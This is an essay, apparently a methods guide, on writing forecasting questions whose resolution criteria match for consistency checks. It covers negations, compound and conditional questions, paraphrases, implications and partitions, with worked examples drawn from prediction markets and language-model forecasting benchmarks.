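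Suppose a tester pairs "Will Central Park reach 90°F tomorrow?" with "Will LaGuardia stay below 90°F tomorrow?" If only Central Park reaches 90°F, both resolve Yes, and if only LaGuardia does, both resolve No. The mismatch is harmless when everyone expects a high of 75°F, because both cases are unlikely, but it can account for most of the measured violation when forecasters expect about 90°F. Narrow ranges make the problem more common. If a set of questions divides the day's high into two-degree ranges, a one-degree difference between the stations can put their highs in different ranges.

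You can't confirm that two markets match by comparing their prices. Gebele and Matthes found average price differences of 2–4% between markets they considered equivalent, even after allowing for trading costs. They attribute these differences to the difficulty of trading across platforms rather than to different beliefs about the event. So a price difference of a few points may come from differences in the resolution criteria or from trading conditions.

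Different final answers are stronger evidence of a mismatch, but people and programs also resolve identical questions differently. Bosse and colleagues gave each of their 1,499 questions to three automated resolvers that used the same language model. Two of the resolvers also used the same prompt, and they disagreed on 70 questions. If two platforms resolve the same headline event differently, the tester still has to find the clause that explains the difference.

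Confirmation rules add a second event to a question, because somebody must also announce or report what happened. A draft question from Paleka and colleagues asks whether a listeria outbreak will cause more than five confirmed deaths by the end of August 2024. To resolve Yes, it needs official confirmation by that date and reports in two reputable news outlets. It resolves No if the death toll "remains 5 or fewer". Neither rule covers the case where six people die in August but officials don't confirm the sixth death until September. If the resolver answers No for lack of confirmation, a partner question about whether five or fewer people will have died also resolves No, leaving a gap in which neither question resolves Yes.

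Agencies also revise their figures, so a figure on a set date can differ from the final one. Bosse and colleagues ask how many named storms a US National Hurricane Center summary will list "as of 23:59 UTC on November 30, 2025", and in another question they ask for the "final" figure for the season's total storm energy. The centre reviews each storm after the season and sometimes changes its recorded strength. If it upgrades a storm to a major hurricane in February, a question about the number of major hurricanes listed on 30 November can resolve No while a question about the final number resolves Yes. A downgrade can have the opposite effect, so a Yes on either question doesn't imply a Yes on the other.

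A question's rules can change after a platform publishes them. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the settlement history of 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,570 rule updates, at least 1,549 of which were clarifications by the question's creator. He also linked clarifications to individual settlement requests, and 83% of those links involved a clarification that arrived after the request opened but before anyone proposed an answer. Two questions whose rules match at first may therefore stop matching later. The tester should save the rules the forecaster saw and judge the forecasts against those, because failing to anticipate a clarification is not incoherence.

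Void rules can also differ in their payouts. Polymarket's settlement system has a third result, "unknown", that pays half to each side. If a forecaster gives 60% to a home win and 20% to a cancellation that pays half, a Yes share is worth 70 cents to her. A tester who treats the half payment as a void would expect a forecast of 75% (60/80).

### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts use a thought experiment called the clairvoyant test, or clarity test, to find unclear questions. The analyst imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but refuses to interpret the question. The question is clear if she could answer it immediately without asking what it means; otherwise it needs to be rewritten.

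The Indian crop question fails the clairvoyant test because a clairvoyant who knew that yields and production would both be 2% above the five-year average would still have to ask whether the opening sentence or the later definition takes priority. The GDP question fails if she has to ask whether figures published after the deadline count.

Each of the New York temperature questions passes, because the clairvoyant can look up the high in Central Park and the high at LaGuardia. But she might answer Yes to one and No to the other, since they are about different thermometers. A tester who improves each question separately, until every reader agrees on what it means, can still end up with a pair whose resolution criteria don't match.

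Two questions can have matching resolution criteria even if both are vague. A clairvoyant would have to ask how many infections count as "a large number" before answering, but a question that uses this phrase and its opposite still form a valid negation pair if the rules require the resolver to give them opposite answers.

To apply the thought experiment to a pair of questions, we instead ask the clairvoyant to search all possible futures for one in which the two answers break the assumed relation. The field-by-field comparison is a practical substitute, because each difference between the rules suggests how such a future could arise. For the temperature pair, it is a day when the two stations' readings fall on opposite sides of 90°F.

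A question can also pass the clairvoyant test and still be hard for people to resolve. Bosse and colleagues give the example of whether the US Department of Transportation will list any awards from a road-safety grant on its web pages between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A resolver who visits in January doesn't know what the pages looked like on every day of that period, as a clairvoyant would. Depending on the prompt, one language model either found that it couldn't verify the answer or consulted archived copies of the pages. Another resolved the question from the current page because its latest update fell within the window.

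### How often criteria are ambiguous

Bosse and colleagues estimated how often generated questions have to be annulled, or declared void. Their system wrote 14,073 questions, and separate model calls graded each one for quality, ambiguity and whether an automated resolver could settle it. They kept only the questions with the top grade on all three, which left 1,499 after they removed duplicates. An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 by hand and decided that 3 needed to be annulled. Starting from the assumption that every annulment rate was equally likely, Bosse and colleagues estimated the rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

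They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human-written questions. The evidence that it exceeds them is weak, because the interval includes 8% and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in subject or in how long the questions stayed open. Their questions all resolved within about three months, which left little time for a source to disappear or a situation to become confusing.

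The annulment rate also depends on who resolves the questions. The automated resolvers annulled only 5 of all 1,499 questions (0.3%), and in the hand-checked sample they annulled one of the three that the expert did. External forecasters who read 149 of the questions without resolving them rejected 12 (about 8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. This figure may be higher than the annulment rate partly because an ambiguous clause causes a problem only if the case it covers occurs.

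Paleka and colleagues discarded questions at a far higher rate. They gave 4,762 questions to a language model with internet access and dropped 2,095 (44%) because the model couldn't resolve them or disagreed with the answer from the original news article. That figure includes questions dropped because of missing information or plain errors as well as unclear wording, so it is a poor estimate of ambiguity alone.

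On prediction markets, traders can dispute an answer they think is wrong. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) examined dispute records for 529,408 Polymarket markets and found disputes in 1,634 (0.31%). To find out which rules attract disputes, they compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). If that pattern holds across the scale, rules that are four grades harder to read have more than twice the odds of a dispute.

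Harder language may cause some of these disputes, but complicated events also need complicated rules, and the study can't separate these explanations. Markets with at least one clause for unusual cases, such as a postponement or a tie, also had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute compared with markets without one. Among the markets with such clauses, those with fuller coverage of unusual cases had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that creators add these clauses when they expect trouble.

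These rates don't measure how often two questions fail to match. A dispute about Polymarket's temperature market concerns what the thermometer at LaGuardia recorded, and settling it correctly wouldn't reveal that Kalshi uses Central Park. Mahrous and Di Pietro generally found the fewest disputes where a source directly reports a number. Disputes occurred in 0.08% of markets that used an automated price feed, compared with 1.01% of markets with no identifiable source. Naming a precise source for each question makes disputes less likely, but the two questions match only if they name the same source.

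Annulments can also leave a valid pair intact. All three that the expert found came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish what the question needed. A question and its negation still match if they rely on the same missing source and both are void without it, but not if only one is void.

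Another problem with dispute rates is that people challenge answers when money is at stake. Of the markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro examined for disputes, 0.31% were disputed, and these accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume. Nobody loses money on a question written for a consistency test, so a bad pair of questions can stay in the data unchallenged.

Gebele and Matthes come closer to counting mismatches because they classify pairs rather than single questions. Across ten platforms, they found 6,709 links between equivalent markets and 6,421 links in which a Yes on one market implies a Yes on the other, but not the reverse. Many of these one-way links join markets that differ on purpose, such as one on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and another on him winning at least 300 electoral votes, so the figures don't measure how often writers create mismatches by accident. But someone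 who searches different platforms for ready-made paraphrases should expect one-way implications almost as often as equivalents.

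## Writing negations, compound questions and conditional questions

Questions from different platforms often differ in their details, so it is usually easier to write the related questions yourself by adding "not", "and", "or" or "if" to a question you already have. The effect of these words in English depends on the sentence, unlike in formal logic, where each has one fixed effect. In a forecasting question, the added word also has to apply to the resolution criteria in the body.

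### Contradictory and contrary questions

A question and its true negation are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them resolves Yes whatever happens. Many everyday opposites are only contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. Winning and losing are contraries in football because a match can end in a draw. Using contraries in a negation check leaves a gap:

| Original | Tempting opposite | When both resolve No | True negation |
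|---|---|---|---|
| Will the price rise this year? | Will the price fall this year? | The price ends the year unchanged | Will the price fall or stay the same this year? |
| Will all seven G7 countries sign by June? | Will none of the G7 countries sign by June? | Three of them sign | Will at least one G7 country not have signed by June? |
| Will unemployment stay below 5% all year? | Will unemployment stay at 5% or more all year? | It passes 5% in the autumn | Will unemployment reach 5% at any time this year? |
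| Will the Senate pass the bill this year? | Will the Senate reject the bill this year? | The Senate never votes on it | Will the year end without the Senate passing the bill? |

The errors in the G7 and unemployment examples come from scope, which is how much of the sentence "not" applies to. "Not all seven countries will sign" denies the whole original statement, but some readers will take "All seven countries will not sign" to mean that no country signs.

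"Or" causes the same problem. One example in Paleka and colleagues' prompts for GPT-4o is about whether any of the UK, France or Germany will legalise human cloning by 2030. Someone might write the negation as "Will the UK, France or Germany not legalise human cloning by 2030?" One reader will answer Yes if at least one country does not legalise it, and another only if all three do not. "Will none of the three legalise it by 2030?" has only one reading. It helps to put "it is not the case that" in front of the entire original, work out which outcomes that covers, and then rephrase it in normal English.

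Other questions presuppose an event that might not happen. "Will SpaceX's first crew on Mars return safely by 2040?" assumes that a crew lands. If none does, one resolver might answer No and another might void the question. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to a crew landing and returning safely by 2040, 5% to a crew landing and not returning safely, and 90% to no landing. If the question and its supposed negation, "Will SpaceX's first crew on Mars not return safely by 2040?", are both void without a landing, her answers are 0.5 and 0.5, and she passes the consistency check. If both resolve No, her answers are 0.05 and 0.05, and her violation score is 1.66, which is 166 times the threshold. The writer should either make both questions void without a landing or ask whether SpaceX will land a crew and bring it home safely by 2040, in which case the negation resolves Yes if no crew lands.

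Even the word "fail" can do this, because it suggests that somebody tried. If a negation uses it, the body should make clear that never trying also counts.

Confirmation clauses create a third case between Yes and No. Suppose investigators are looking into a pipeline leak. A forecaster gives 30% to their confirming sabotage by 31 December, 45% to their ruling it out, and 25% to their reaching no finding by then. The original question is whether they will confirm by that date that sabotage caused the leak. Here are two candidates for its negation:

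- **Contrary:** Will investigators confirm by 31 December that sabotage did not cause the leak?
- **Contradictory:** Will 31 December pass without investigators confirming that sabotage caused the leak?

The contrary requires that sabotage was *confirmed not to have happened*. The contradictory requires only that it was *not confirmed to have happened*, so it also covers the case where investigators reach no finding. The forecaster's honest answers are 0.30 for the original, 0.45 for the contrary and 0.70 for the contradictory. Pairing the original with the contrary gives a score of about 0.066, more than six times the threshold.

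### A negation of the Moon question

The Russian Moon question combines several of these problems. Its body requires a landing and safe return before 1 January 2030, and official recognition of the mission by Roscosmos (the Russian space agency) or another authoritative agency. Joint missions count if Russians are in the landing crew. Any other outcome resolves No. Ambiguous or missing information by the resolution date also resolves No, unless a space agency has confirmed the mission's success.

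A writer who corrects the title and negates the main condition, but copies the last rule, gets something like this:

> **Faulty negation: Will Russia fail to complete a crewed Moon landing before 2030?**
>
> This question resolves Yes if Russia does not land astronauts on the Moon and return them safely to Earth before 1 January 2030. A joint mission counts as Russian if Russian astronauts are in the crew that lands. If public information is ambiguous or missing by the resolution date, this question resolves No.

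Imagine that a Russian crew lands in December 2029, and reports then conflict about whether it got home alive. If no space agency confirms that the mission succeeded, both questions resolve No. The default rule in the original puts unclear cases on the No side, so a true negation has to put them on the Yes side:

> **Correct negation: Will there be no officially recognised Russian crewed Moon landing and safe return before 2030?**
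>
> This question resolves No if Russia completes a crewed mission that lands astronauts on the Moon and returns them safely to Earth before 1 January 2030, and Roscosmos or another authoritative space agency officially recognises the mission by 31 December 2030. A joint mission counts if Russian astronauts are in the crew that lands. The question resolves Yes in every other case, including when no mission launches, when a mission doesn't meet all the criteria, and when public information is ambiguous or missing and no space agency has confirmed success by 31 December 2030.

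The correct version lists the original's conditions for Yes as its own conditions for No, and resolves Yes in every other case. This is safer than reversing the original clause by clause, because any case the writer forgets still resolves correctly.

| What people know by the resolution date | Original | Faulty negation | Correct negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A space agency has confirmed a landing and safe return | Yes | No | No |
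| There was clearly no successful mission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports conflict, and no agency has confirmed success | No | No | Yes |

The faulty version would be worse if its writer had also copied the recognition rule, so that a space agency had to recognise the failure. Agencies seldom announce that a mission didn't take place. If Russia sent nobody to the Moon, which is by far the most likely outcome, both questions could then resolve No.

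The pair would probably pass the check even if only the default rule were copied. If a forecaster gives 1% to a recognised landing and return, her honest answers fail only when she gives at least about 3% to an unclear outcome, which is high for an event as public as a Moon landing. But a tester who uses the same template for sabotage, secret weapons tests or a dictator's health will get large gaps, because those outcomes often stay unclear.

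The default rule also depends on "the resolution date", which the body never states. The stored date, which the forecaster doesn't see, is a year after the mission's deadline. Someone writing a negation might reasonably assume the resolution date is the end of 2029 and put that into the new body. If a crew returns in the last week of 2029 and Roscosmos recognises the mission in January 2030, the original resolves Yes under its stored date. The negation also resolves Yes, because Roscosmos had not recognised the mission by the end of 2029. The writer should put the deadline for official recognition in the bodies of both questions.

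### Compound questions

The word "or" is ambiguous in two ways. "Will the minister resign or will the government fall?" can sound like a request to pick which of the two will happen. Paleka and colleagues warn GPT-4o about this and recommend "Will either of the following occur: (a) … (b) …?" That makes it clear that the answer is Yes or No, but some readers will still take "either" to mean one and not both. Suppose P has a probability of 0.5 and an independent Q has 0.4. The probability of at least one is 0.70, but the probability of exactly one is 0.50. The and/or check requires F(P) + F(Q) to equal F(P or Q) + F(P and Q), and here F(P) + F(Q) is 0.90. A forecaster who reads "or" as "exactly one" answers 0.50 for "P or Q" and 0.20 for "P and Q", which sum to only 0.70. Asking "Will at least one of the following happen?" removes the ambiguity.

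Longer compound questions need to show how their parts are grouped. If only C happens, "A and B, or C" resolves Yes, but "A, and B or C" doesn't. Paleka and colleagues suggest nested lists, with an outer "either" and an inner "both".

Grouping also matters in the check that they call But, which uses the questions P, "Q but not P", and "P or Q". The last can happen in two ways that exclude each other, either because P happens or because Q happens without it, so the probabilities must satisfy

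$$F(P \text{ or } Q) = F(P) + F(Q \text{ but not } P)$$

If the writer phrases the middle question as "not P and Q", some readers will read it as "not (P and Q)", which resolves Yes even when neither event happens.

Paleka and colleagues tell GPT-4o that keeping every detail from the bodies of both original questions matters most, because the forecaster sees the compound question without the originals. But a writer can keep every detail and still apply one to the wrong thing. Default rules are the easiest details to misapply. In the pipeline leak example, suppose P is the question of whether investigators will confirm sabotage by 31 December, and it resolves No if they reach no finding. Q is whether the owner will close the pipeline by then, and the forecaster gives closure a 60% chance whatever the investigators find.

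Without a finding, P resolves No, so "Q but not P" should resolve Yes if the owner closes the pipeline. Its correct probability is 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Suppose the writer ends the compound body with "if the cause of the leak is unclear, this question resolves No." The forecaster can then count only the cases in which the investigators rule out sabotage, and answers 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. She gives 0.30 to P and 0.72 to "P or Q", so the But check compares 0.72 with 0.30 + 0.27 = 0.57. The score is about 0.018, and she fails because the writer copied the clause from a question where it was correct.

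The same clause can also make "P or Q" resolve incorrectly. If the investigators reach no finding and the owner closes the pipeline, "P or Q" should resolve Yes because Q did, but the clause resolves it No. If the writer adds the clause to both compounds, the forecaster's answer to "P or Q" drops to 0.57, and she passes the check even though both compounds have the wrong rules. To avoid this, the body should tell the resolver to resolve each component under its own rules, including its default rule, before combining the answers.

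### Deadlines in compound questions

One example from Paleka and colleagues combines two questions about events before 1 January 2028: whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management, and whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy. The compound title puts the shared deadline first, then lists the two events as (a) and (b). This works well here, and their instructions encourage such simplification wherever the questions allow it, but it goes wrong when the deadlines differ.

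Suppose P must happen by the end of 2026 and Q by the end of 2028. A forecaster gives P a 20% chance of happening by its deadline and a 15% chance of happening for the first time in 2027 or 2028. She gives Q a 30% chance by its deadline, independently of P. Since only one of the two has to happen for "P or Q" to resolve Yes, its correct probability is

$$0.20 + 0.30 - 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.44$$

If the writer gives the compound a single deadline of 2028, P gets two extra years and its probability inside the compound rises to 0.35. The honest answer is then

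$$0.35 + 0.30 - 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.545$$

One consistency check requires that the probability of "P or Q" be no higher than the sum of the probabilities of P and Q, which is 0.50 here. So a coherent forecaster gives "P or Q" a probability above this limit.

She still passes this check, with a violation score of only about 0.0016, because the excess is small and the check can spread it over three forecasts. The same mistake is more serious in the and/or check. If the writer also drops P's deadline from "P and Q", the forecaster's answer to that question rises from 0.06 to 0.105. Her answers to the two compounds then sum to 0.65 instead of 0.50, and she fails with a score of about 0.016. A check that only requires "P and Q" to be no likelier than either component would miss the mistake, since 0.105 is below 0.20.

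The violation is larger if P is likely to happen late. Suppose P has a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and another 35% chance of happening in the following two years, while Q has a 10% chance. A forecaster who answers the faulty "P or Q" question honestly will then say 0.46, when the maximum coherent answer is 0.15, and the score rises to about 0.12.

The pipeline can reasonably give each compound question the later of the two resolution dates if that date only marks when the answer will be final, since "P or Q" can't resolve No until both deadlines have passed. The mistake is treating that date as the deadline for both events. A safe version keeps each event's own deadline, as in "Will at least one of the following happen: (a) P by 31 December 2026; (b) Q by 31 December 2028?"

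### Conditional questions

"If P happens, will Q happen?" needs a rule for what to do if P doesn't happen. The conditional check assumes that the question is then void. Without such a rule, a resolver might answer No, on the grounds that Q didn't follow from P. Someone trained in logic might answer Yes, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose a forecaster gives P a probability of 0.40 and thinks Q has a 50% chance if P happens. She gives "P and Q" a probability of 0.20, and the check compares that with the product of her other two answers:

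| If P doesn't happen, the conditional question | Honest answer | Answer × F(P) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is void | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| resolves No | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.031 |
| resolves Yes | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.019 |

A writer can end up with the middle row by accident, by adding "Given that P happens" to the title and leaving Q's body unchanged. Many bodies end by saying that the question resolves No in all other cases, and a careful forecaster will apply that to cases where P doesn't happen. The body of a conditional question should therefore state that the question is void if P resolves No.

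Combining a conditional question with another question is even harder. Paleka and colleagues suggest wording "P or (given A, then Q)" as "Will either of the following occur given their respective conditions are met?" This doesn't specify whether the whole question is void or depends on P alone if A doesn't happen. In a related experiment, they avoided some nested conditionals because forms such as "P given (Q given R)" have no basis in probability theory. It's best to keep conditional questions out of compounds.

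Some checks need two conditional questions, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't. The overall probability must then be an average of the two:

$$F(P) = F(P \text{ given } Q) \times F(Q) + F(P \text{ given not } Q) \times (1 - F(Q))$$

The formula uses 1 − F(Q) for the probability of "not Q", which is correct only if the two conditions together cover every case. Paleka and colleagues pair "Given the Democratic Party gains a majority" in the US House of Representatives with "Conditional on the Democratic Party failing to gain a majority". These conditions cover every case, including a House in which no party has a majority.

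Contrary conditions, such as "sabotage confirmed" and "sabotage ruled out", leave some cases out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an insurer will pay for the pipeline leak if investigators confirm sabotage, 80% if they rule it out, and 20% if they reach no finding. With her earlier probabilities for the investigation, the overall chance of payment is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.44. If the tester uses only "sabotage confirmed" and "sabotage ruled out" as conditions, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.59, and the forecaster seems to contradict herself by 15 percentage points. If the second condition is "sabotage not confirmed" instead, her answer is 0.41/0.70, or about 0.586, and the formula gives 0.44.

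Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format for forecasting A both if B happens and if it doesn't, with both conditions taken from one existing question. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* calls B the parent question and gives it an "if yes" and an "if no" branch. If the conditions are that B *resolves* Yes and that B *resolves* No, they keep B's deadline and default rules, and nobody has to write a negation. The two branches then cover every outcome except B being voided.

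### Learning that a condition holds

The conditional check is about what we should expect after learning that the condition holds. That can differ a lot from what would happen if somebody made it hold. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether unemployment will rise after a central bank's next meeting, and holds these beliefs:

| State of the economy | Probability | Chance that the bank cuts rates | Chance that unemployment rises after a cut | Chance that it rises without a cut |
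|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Strong | 70% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

She thinks a cut makes a rise in unemployment less likely in either state of the economy. But the bank mostly cuts rates when the economy is weak, so a cut is evidence of a weak economy. She should therefore put the probability of a rise at 49% after learning of a cut, compared with 20% after learning that the bank didn't cut. If someone forced the bank to cut regardless of the state of the economy, the probability would be 25%, compared with 31.5% if someone prevented a cut.

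Suppose she is then asked, "If the bank cuts rates, will unemployment rise?" If she takes this as a question about the effect of cutting rates, she answers 0.25. The check multiplies this by 0.31, her probability of a cut, to get 0.078, and compares the result with her 0.151 for "the bank cuts rates and unemployment rises". Her beliefs are coherent, but she fails with a score of about 0.014 because she misread an ambiguous question.

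The way testers choose pairs can make this more common. Paleka and colleagues ask a language model to score how worthwhile it is to combine two questions, and keep the 200 highest-scoring combinations out of 2,000 for each check. Their example of a good combination is Donald Trump winning the election and strong economic growth the next year, because his win might affect growth. This method rightly filters out silly pairs, but it favours pairs in which one event could cause the other, and those pairs tend to make people think about effects.

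The wording "Suppose we learn that the bank, acting on its own judgement, has cut rates" makes the intended reading clearer than "if" alone. The void rule also helps, because the forecaster can see from it that only cases where the bank really chooses to cut will count.

### Merged or listed wording

Most of the mistakes above happen when someone rewrites a question's rules to fit a new question. We can avoid that by copying the original questions unchanged and adding a rule for combining their answers. For the Moon question and the SpaceX question, it might look like this:

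> **Will at least one of these happen: Russia completes a crewed Moon landing before 2030, or SpaceX lands people on Mars by the end of 2030?**
>
> Resolve questions A and B separately, each under its own rules. This question resolves Yes if at least one of them resolves Yes, and No if both resolve No. It is void if either is void.
>
> Question A: [full title and body]
>
> Question B: [full title and body]

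The same format works for a negation, with one question and the rule "this question resolves Yes if question A resolves No, and No if question A resolves Yes". The negation automatically reverses the default rule. Even a vague term causes no gap as long as both questions use the same resolver's answer to A.

Paleka and colleagues had two reasons for merging the questions instead. They worried about odd formats, and they had in mind future tests in which a capable model might judge whether a group of forecasts makes sense together, without relying on simple logical operations. Questions that read naturally would be easier to use in such tests.

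The worry about formats is serious, because a forecaster that is coherent on normal questions might handle a page of nested rules badly. The other reason matters only to someone who plans to build such a judge. Both must be weighed against the difficulty of making merged criteria match the compound event. With listed wording, a simple program can assemble the question, and the relation holds by construction. Fluri and colleagues similarly chose to use mainly rules that always hold, so that every violation would be a real bug, although they may have found fewer bugs as a result.

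*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that regularly tests language models on new forecasting questions. Half of each set of 1,000 questions were "combination questions", each pairing two standard questions from the same source. Forecasters had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of answers: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. For questions generated from datasets, they did this for eight dates ranging from a week to ten years ahead, making 32 forecasts per pair.

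Checking the forecasts for the four combinations of two questions' outcomes doesn't require writing a merged question or a separate negation. If neither question can be void, exactly one combination must occur, so the four probabilities must sum to 1. The probabilities of "both" and "only the first" must also sum to the forecast for the first question alone, which a tester can check because ForecastBench includes the component questions in the same set.

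Listing the questions may also make it easier to pass the and/or check without thinking about how the events are related. A forecaster can estimate the two probabilities separately and multiply them, and her answers will pass even if the events are closely linked, such as a recession and a record high in the stock market. The human forecasters in ForecastBench didn't answer combination questions, so Karger and colleagues calculated the humans' forecasts for those questions this way. They acknowledged that assuming independence put the humans at a disadvantage.

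ForecastBench no longer seems to use combination questions. After its relaunch in late 2025, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described a set of 500 questions, 250 from markets and 250 from datasets. The older sets had the same numbers of standard questions, and the description doesn't mention pairs. ForecastBench's older format is still a good model for a consistency test.

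For most tests, I would be wary of merging the rules, because a natural title with the original bodies listed underneath keeps much of the readability without any rewriting. A tester who worries about the format can check the merged versions of a few dozen compound questions by hand, then give the same forecaster both versions of each. If the answers differ between versions by no more than they do between repeated runs of one version, the format isn't causing the violations.

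## Writing paraphrases, implications and complete sets of outcomes

A program can build a negation or a compound question by copying the original rules under a new title, but a useful paraphrase has to change the words. The questions in an implication or partition also usually have their own wording, so the writer has to make separately written rules fit together.

### Paraphrases

The paraphrase check of Paleka and colleagues requires that P resolves Yes if and only if Q does. That is an implication in each direction, and a bad paraphrase often satisfies only one of them because the rewording has narrowed or widened a term:

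| Original | Rewording | What separates them | Effect of the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the bill by June? | Will the bill become law by June? | Parliament passes it and the president vetoes it | Narrower |
| Will the company dismiss 1,000 employees this year? | Will the company shed 1,000 employees this year? | 1,000 people retire or resign, and it dismisses nobody | Wider |
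| Will anyone in Denmark catch the virus this year? | Will any Dane catch the virus this year? | A German tourist falls ill in Copenhagen, or a Dane falls ill in Spain | Narrower in one way, wider in another |

Writers tend to check only whether the paraphrase follows from the original. This catches the error in the bill example but misses the one in the company example, because a company that dismisses 1,000 employees does shed them. The writer also has to check whether the original follows from the paraphrase, and here it doesn't, since a company can shed 1,000 employees without dismissing them.

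Treating two different questions as paraphrases can produce a violation large enough to fail a coherent forecaster. Someone who gives a bill a 42% chance of passing parliament and a 30% chance of becoming law would get a violation score of about 0.016. If the bill can't become law without passing parliament, the tester can still use the pair as an implication.

A safer way to paraphrase is to reword the title and keep the body unchanged, if the body alone settles every case. This tests less, since the forecaster sees the same rules twice, but it shows whether a different title changes the forecast.

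Small changes also add up when a language model keeps rewording its own output. "Will the central bank raise its main rate this year?" might become "Will the central bank raise interest rates this year?" and then "Will interest rates rise this year?", which a resolver could answer using mortgage rates. If each rewording has up to a 4% chance of resolving differently from the version before it, the third can have up to a 12% chance of resolving differently from the original. Each new version should therefore be compared with the original, not with the previous version.

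It helps to know how much a forecaster's answers vary when the question stays the same. In one experiment in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, five language models forecast 100 events under the usual instructions and three rewrites of them. Each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, changed by about 0.01 or less. But an average can hide large changes on individual questions, so a tester should ask each original question several times and compare the answer to the paraphrase with the spread of those answers.

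### Weaker and vaguer criteria

For P to imply Q, Q must be weaker than P, but writers sometimes make Q vaguer instead. In an epidemic pair that Paleka and colleagues reject, P asks about an infection rate above 15 per 100,000 people over two weeks, and Q asks about "a large number of people". P implies a rate above 10 per 100,000, but it does not imply that a large number of people are infected.

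The vague version can even be stricter than the precise one. On an island with 20,000 residents, four infections are a rate of 20 per 100,000, which is enough to satisfy P, but few resolvers would call four people a large number.

A forecaster who expects a strict resolver might give 20% to the precise question and 12% to the vague one. Her violation score is then about 0.012, so she fails the coherence check even though she predicted the resolver correctly.

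There are several reliable ways to weaken a question about whether something will happen:

- lower a minimum or raise a maximum;
- drop a requirement;
- add another way for the question to resolve Yes;
- move the deadline later.

Deleting a definition from a question makes it vaguer, which is different from weakening it by dropping a requirement. Suppose P is "An attack kills at least ten people." P implies "An attack kills someone," but it may not imply "A major attack occurs," because a resolver might decide that ten deaths don't make an attack major.

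A writer who wants to keep a vague phrase can attach the precise threshold to it. If the writer adds to the body of the epidemic question that any outbreak above 15 per 100,000 counts as large, the implication from P holds. The resolver still has to use judgement about smaller outbreaks, but those cases can't break the implication.

### Thresholds and deadlines

Implications between ordered thresholds are the easiest to write. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a Bitcoin price above $220,000 "by the end of 2026" implies a price above $200,000. The implication is guaranteed only if both questions use the same source, unit and window, and measure the price in the same way.

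"By the end of 2026" could mean on any day up to that date or only on that date. The implication holds if both questions use the same reading, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose the $220,000 question counts any day and the $200,000 question counts only 31 December. A spike above $220,000 followed by a crash that leaves the value below $200,000 on 31 December would then resolve the $220,000 question Yes and the $200,000 question No.

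The same problem arises with any price that can rise and fall. Here are the four combinations for oil, assuming that both questions use closing prices and that the year's last trading day counts as one of the days:

| P | Q | Does P imply Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Above $100 on any day this year | Above $90 on any day this year | Yes |
| Above $100 at year end | Above $90 at year end | Yes |
| Above $100 at year end | Above $90 on any day this year | Yes |
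| Above $100 on any day this year | Above $90 at year end | No |

A forecaster might reasonably give oil a 30% chance of closing above $100 at some point and a 20% chance of ending the year above $90. If a tester treats the last row as an implication, the forecaster's violation score is about 0.013. Using daily highs in one question and closing prices in the other causes a milder version of the same problem, since a price can reach $100 at noon and close at $89.

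If a question asks whether an event will happen by a deadline, a yes for an earlier deadline implies a yes for any later one. A minister who resigns by June has also resigned by December, even if she later returns to office. But a yes to "Will she be a minister on 30 June?" doesn't imply a yes to "Will she be a minister on 31 December?", because she could leave office between those dates.

When a question asks whether something will stay true, a later deadline makes it stronger. If unemployment stays below 5% until December, it also stays below 5% until June. Likewise, "Will no country leave the union by December?" is stronger than the same question about June. A writer who assumes that later deadlines always make questions weaker will get the implication backwards.

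The windows also have to start on the same date. If the June question opens in January and the December question opens in March, and neither states a start date, a resignation in February can resolve the first Yes and the second No.

### Exclusion and completeness

A partition should produce exactly one Yes answer. Let K be the number of Yes answers in a set of m questions, none of which can be void. As with negations, a coherent forecaster's probabilities sum to the expected value of K, so

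$$F(x_1) + \dots + F(x_m) = 1 - \Pr(K=0) + \Pr(K=2) + 2\Pr(K=3) + \dots$$

The gap and overlap formula for two questions extends to sets of any size. Omitted outcomes lower the sum of the probabilities because no question resolves Yes when one of them occurs. If a set of questions about a five-candidate race leaves out a candidate with a 12% chance, honest forecasts for the other four add up to 0.88. A tie raises the sum by its probability times the number of Yes answers beyond the first, so a 2% chance of a three-way tie adds 4 percentage points.

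The questions in a partition must be mutually exclusive, so that at most one resolves Yes, and complete, so that at least one does. Exclusivity means their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, and completeness means they can't sum to less. A tester who has confirmed only exclusivity, as with the Republican and Democratic parties, can flag totals above 1 but has no grounds for flagging totals below it.

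To test a set, the writer looks for courses of events that break each property:

- **Completeness:** The event doesn't take place or happens late, somebody who isn't on the list wins, nobody wins, or the source never publishes a result.
- **Exclusion:** Two people share first place, the winner fits two categories, an office changes hands twice during the window, or two ranges share an endpoint.

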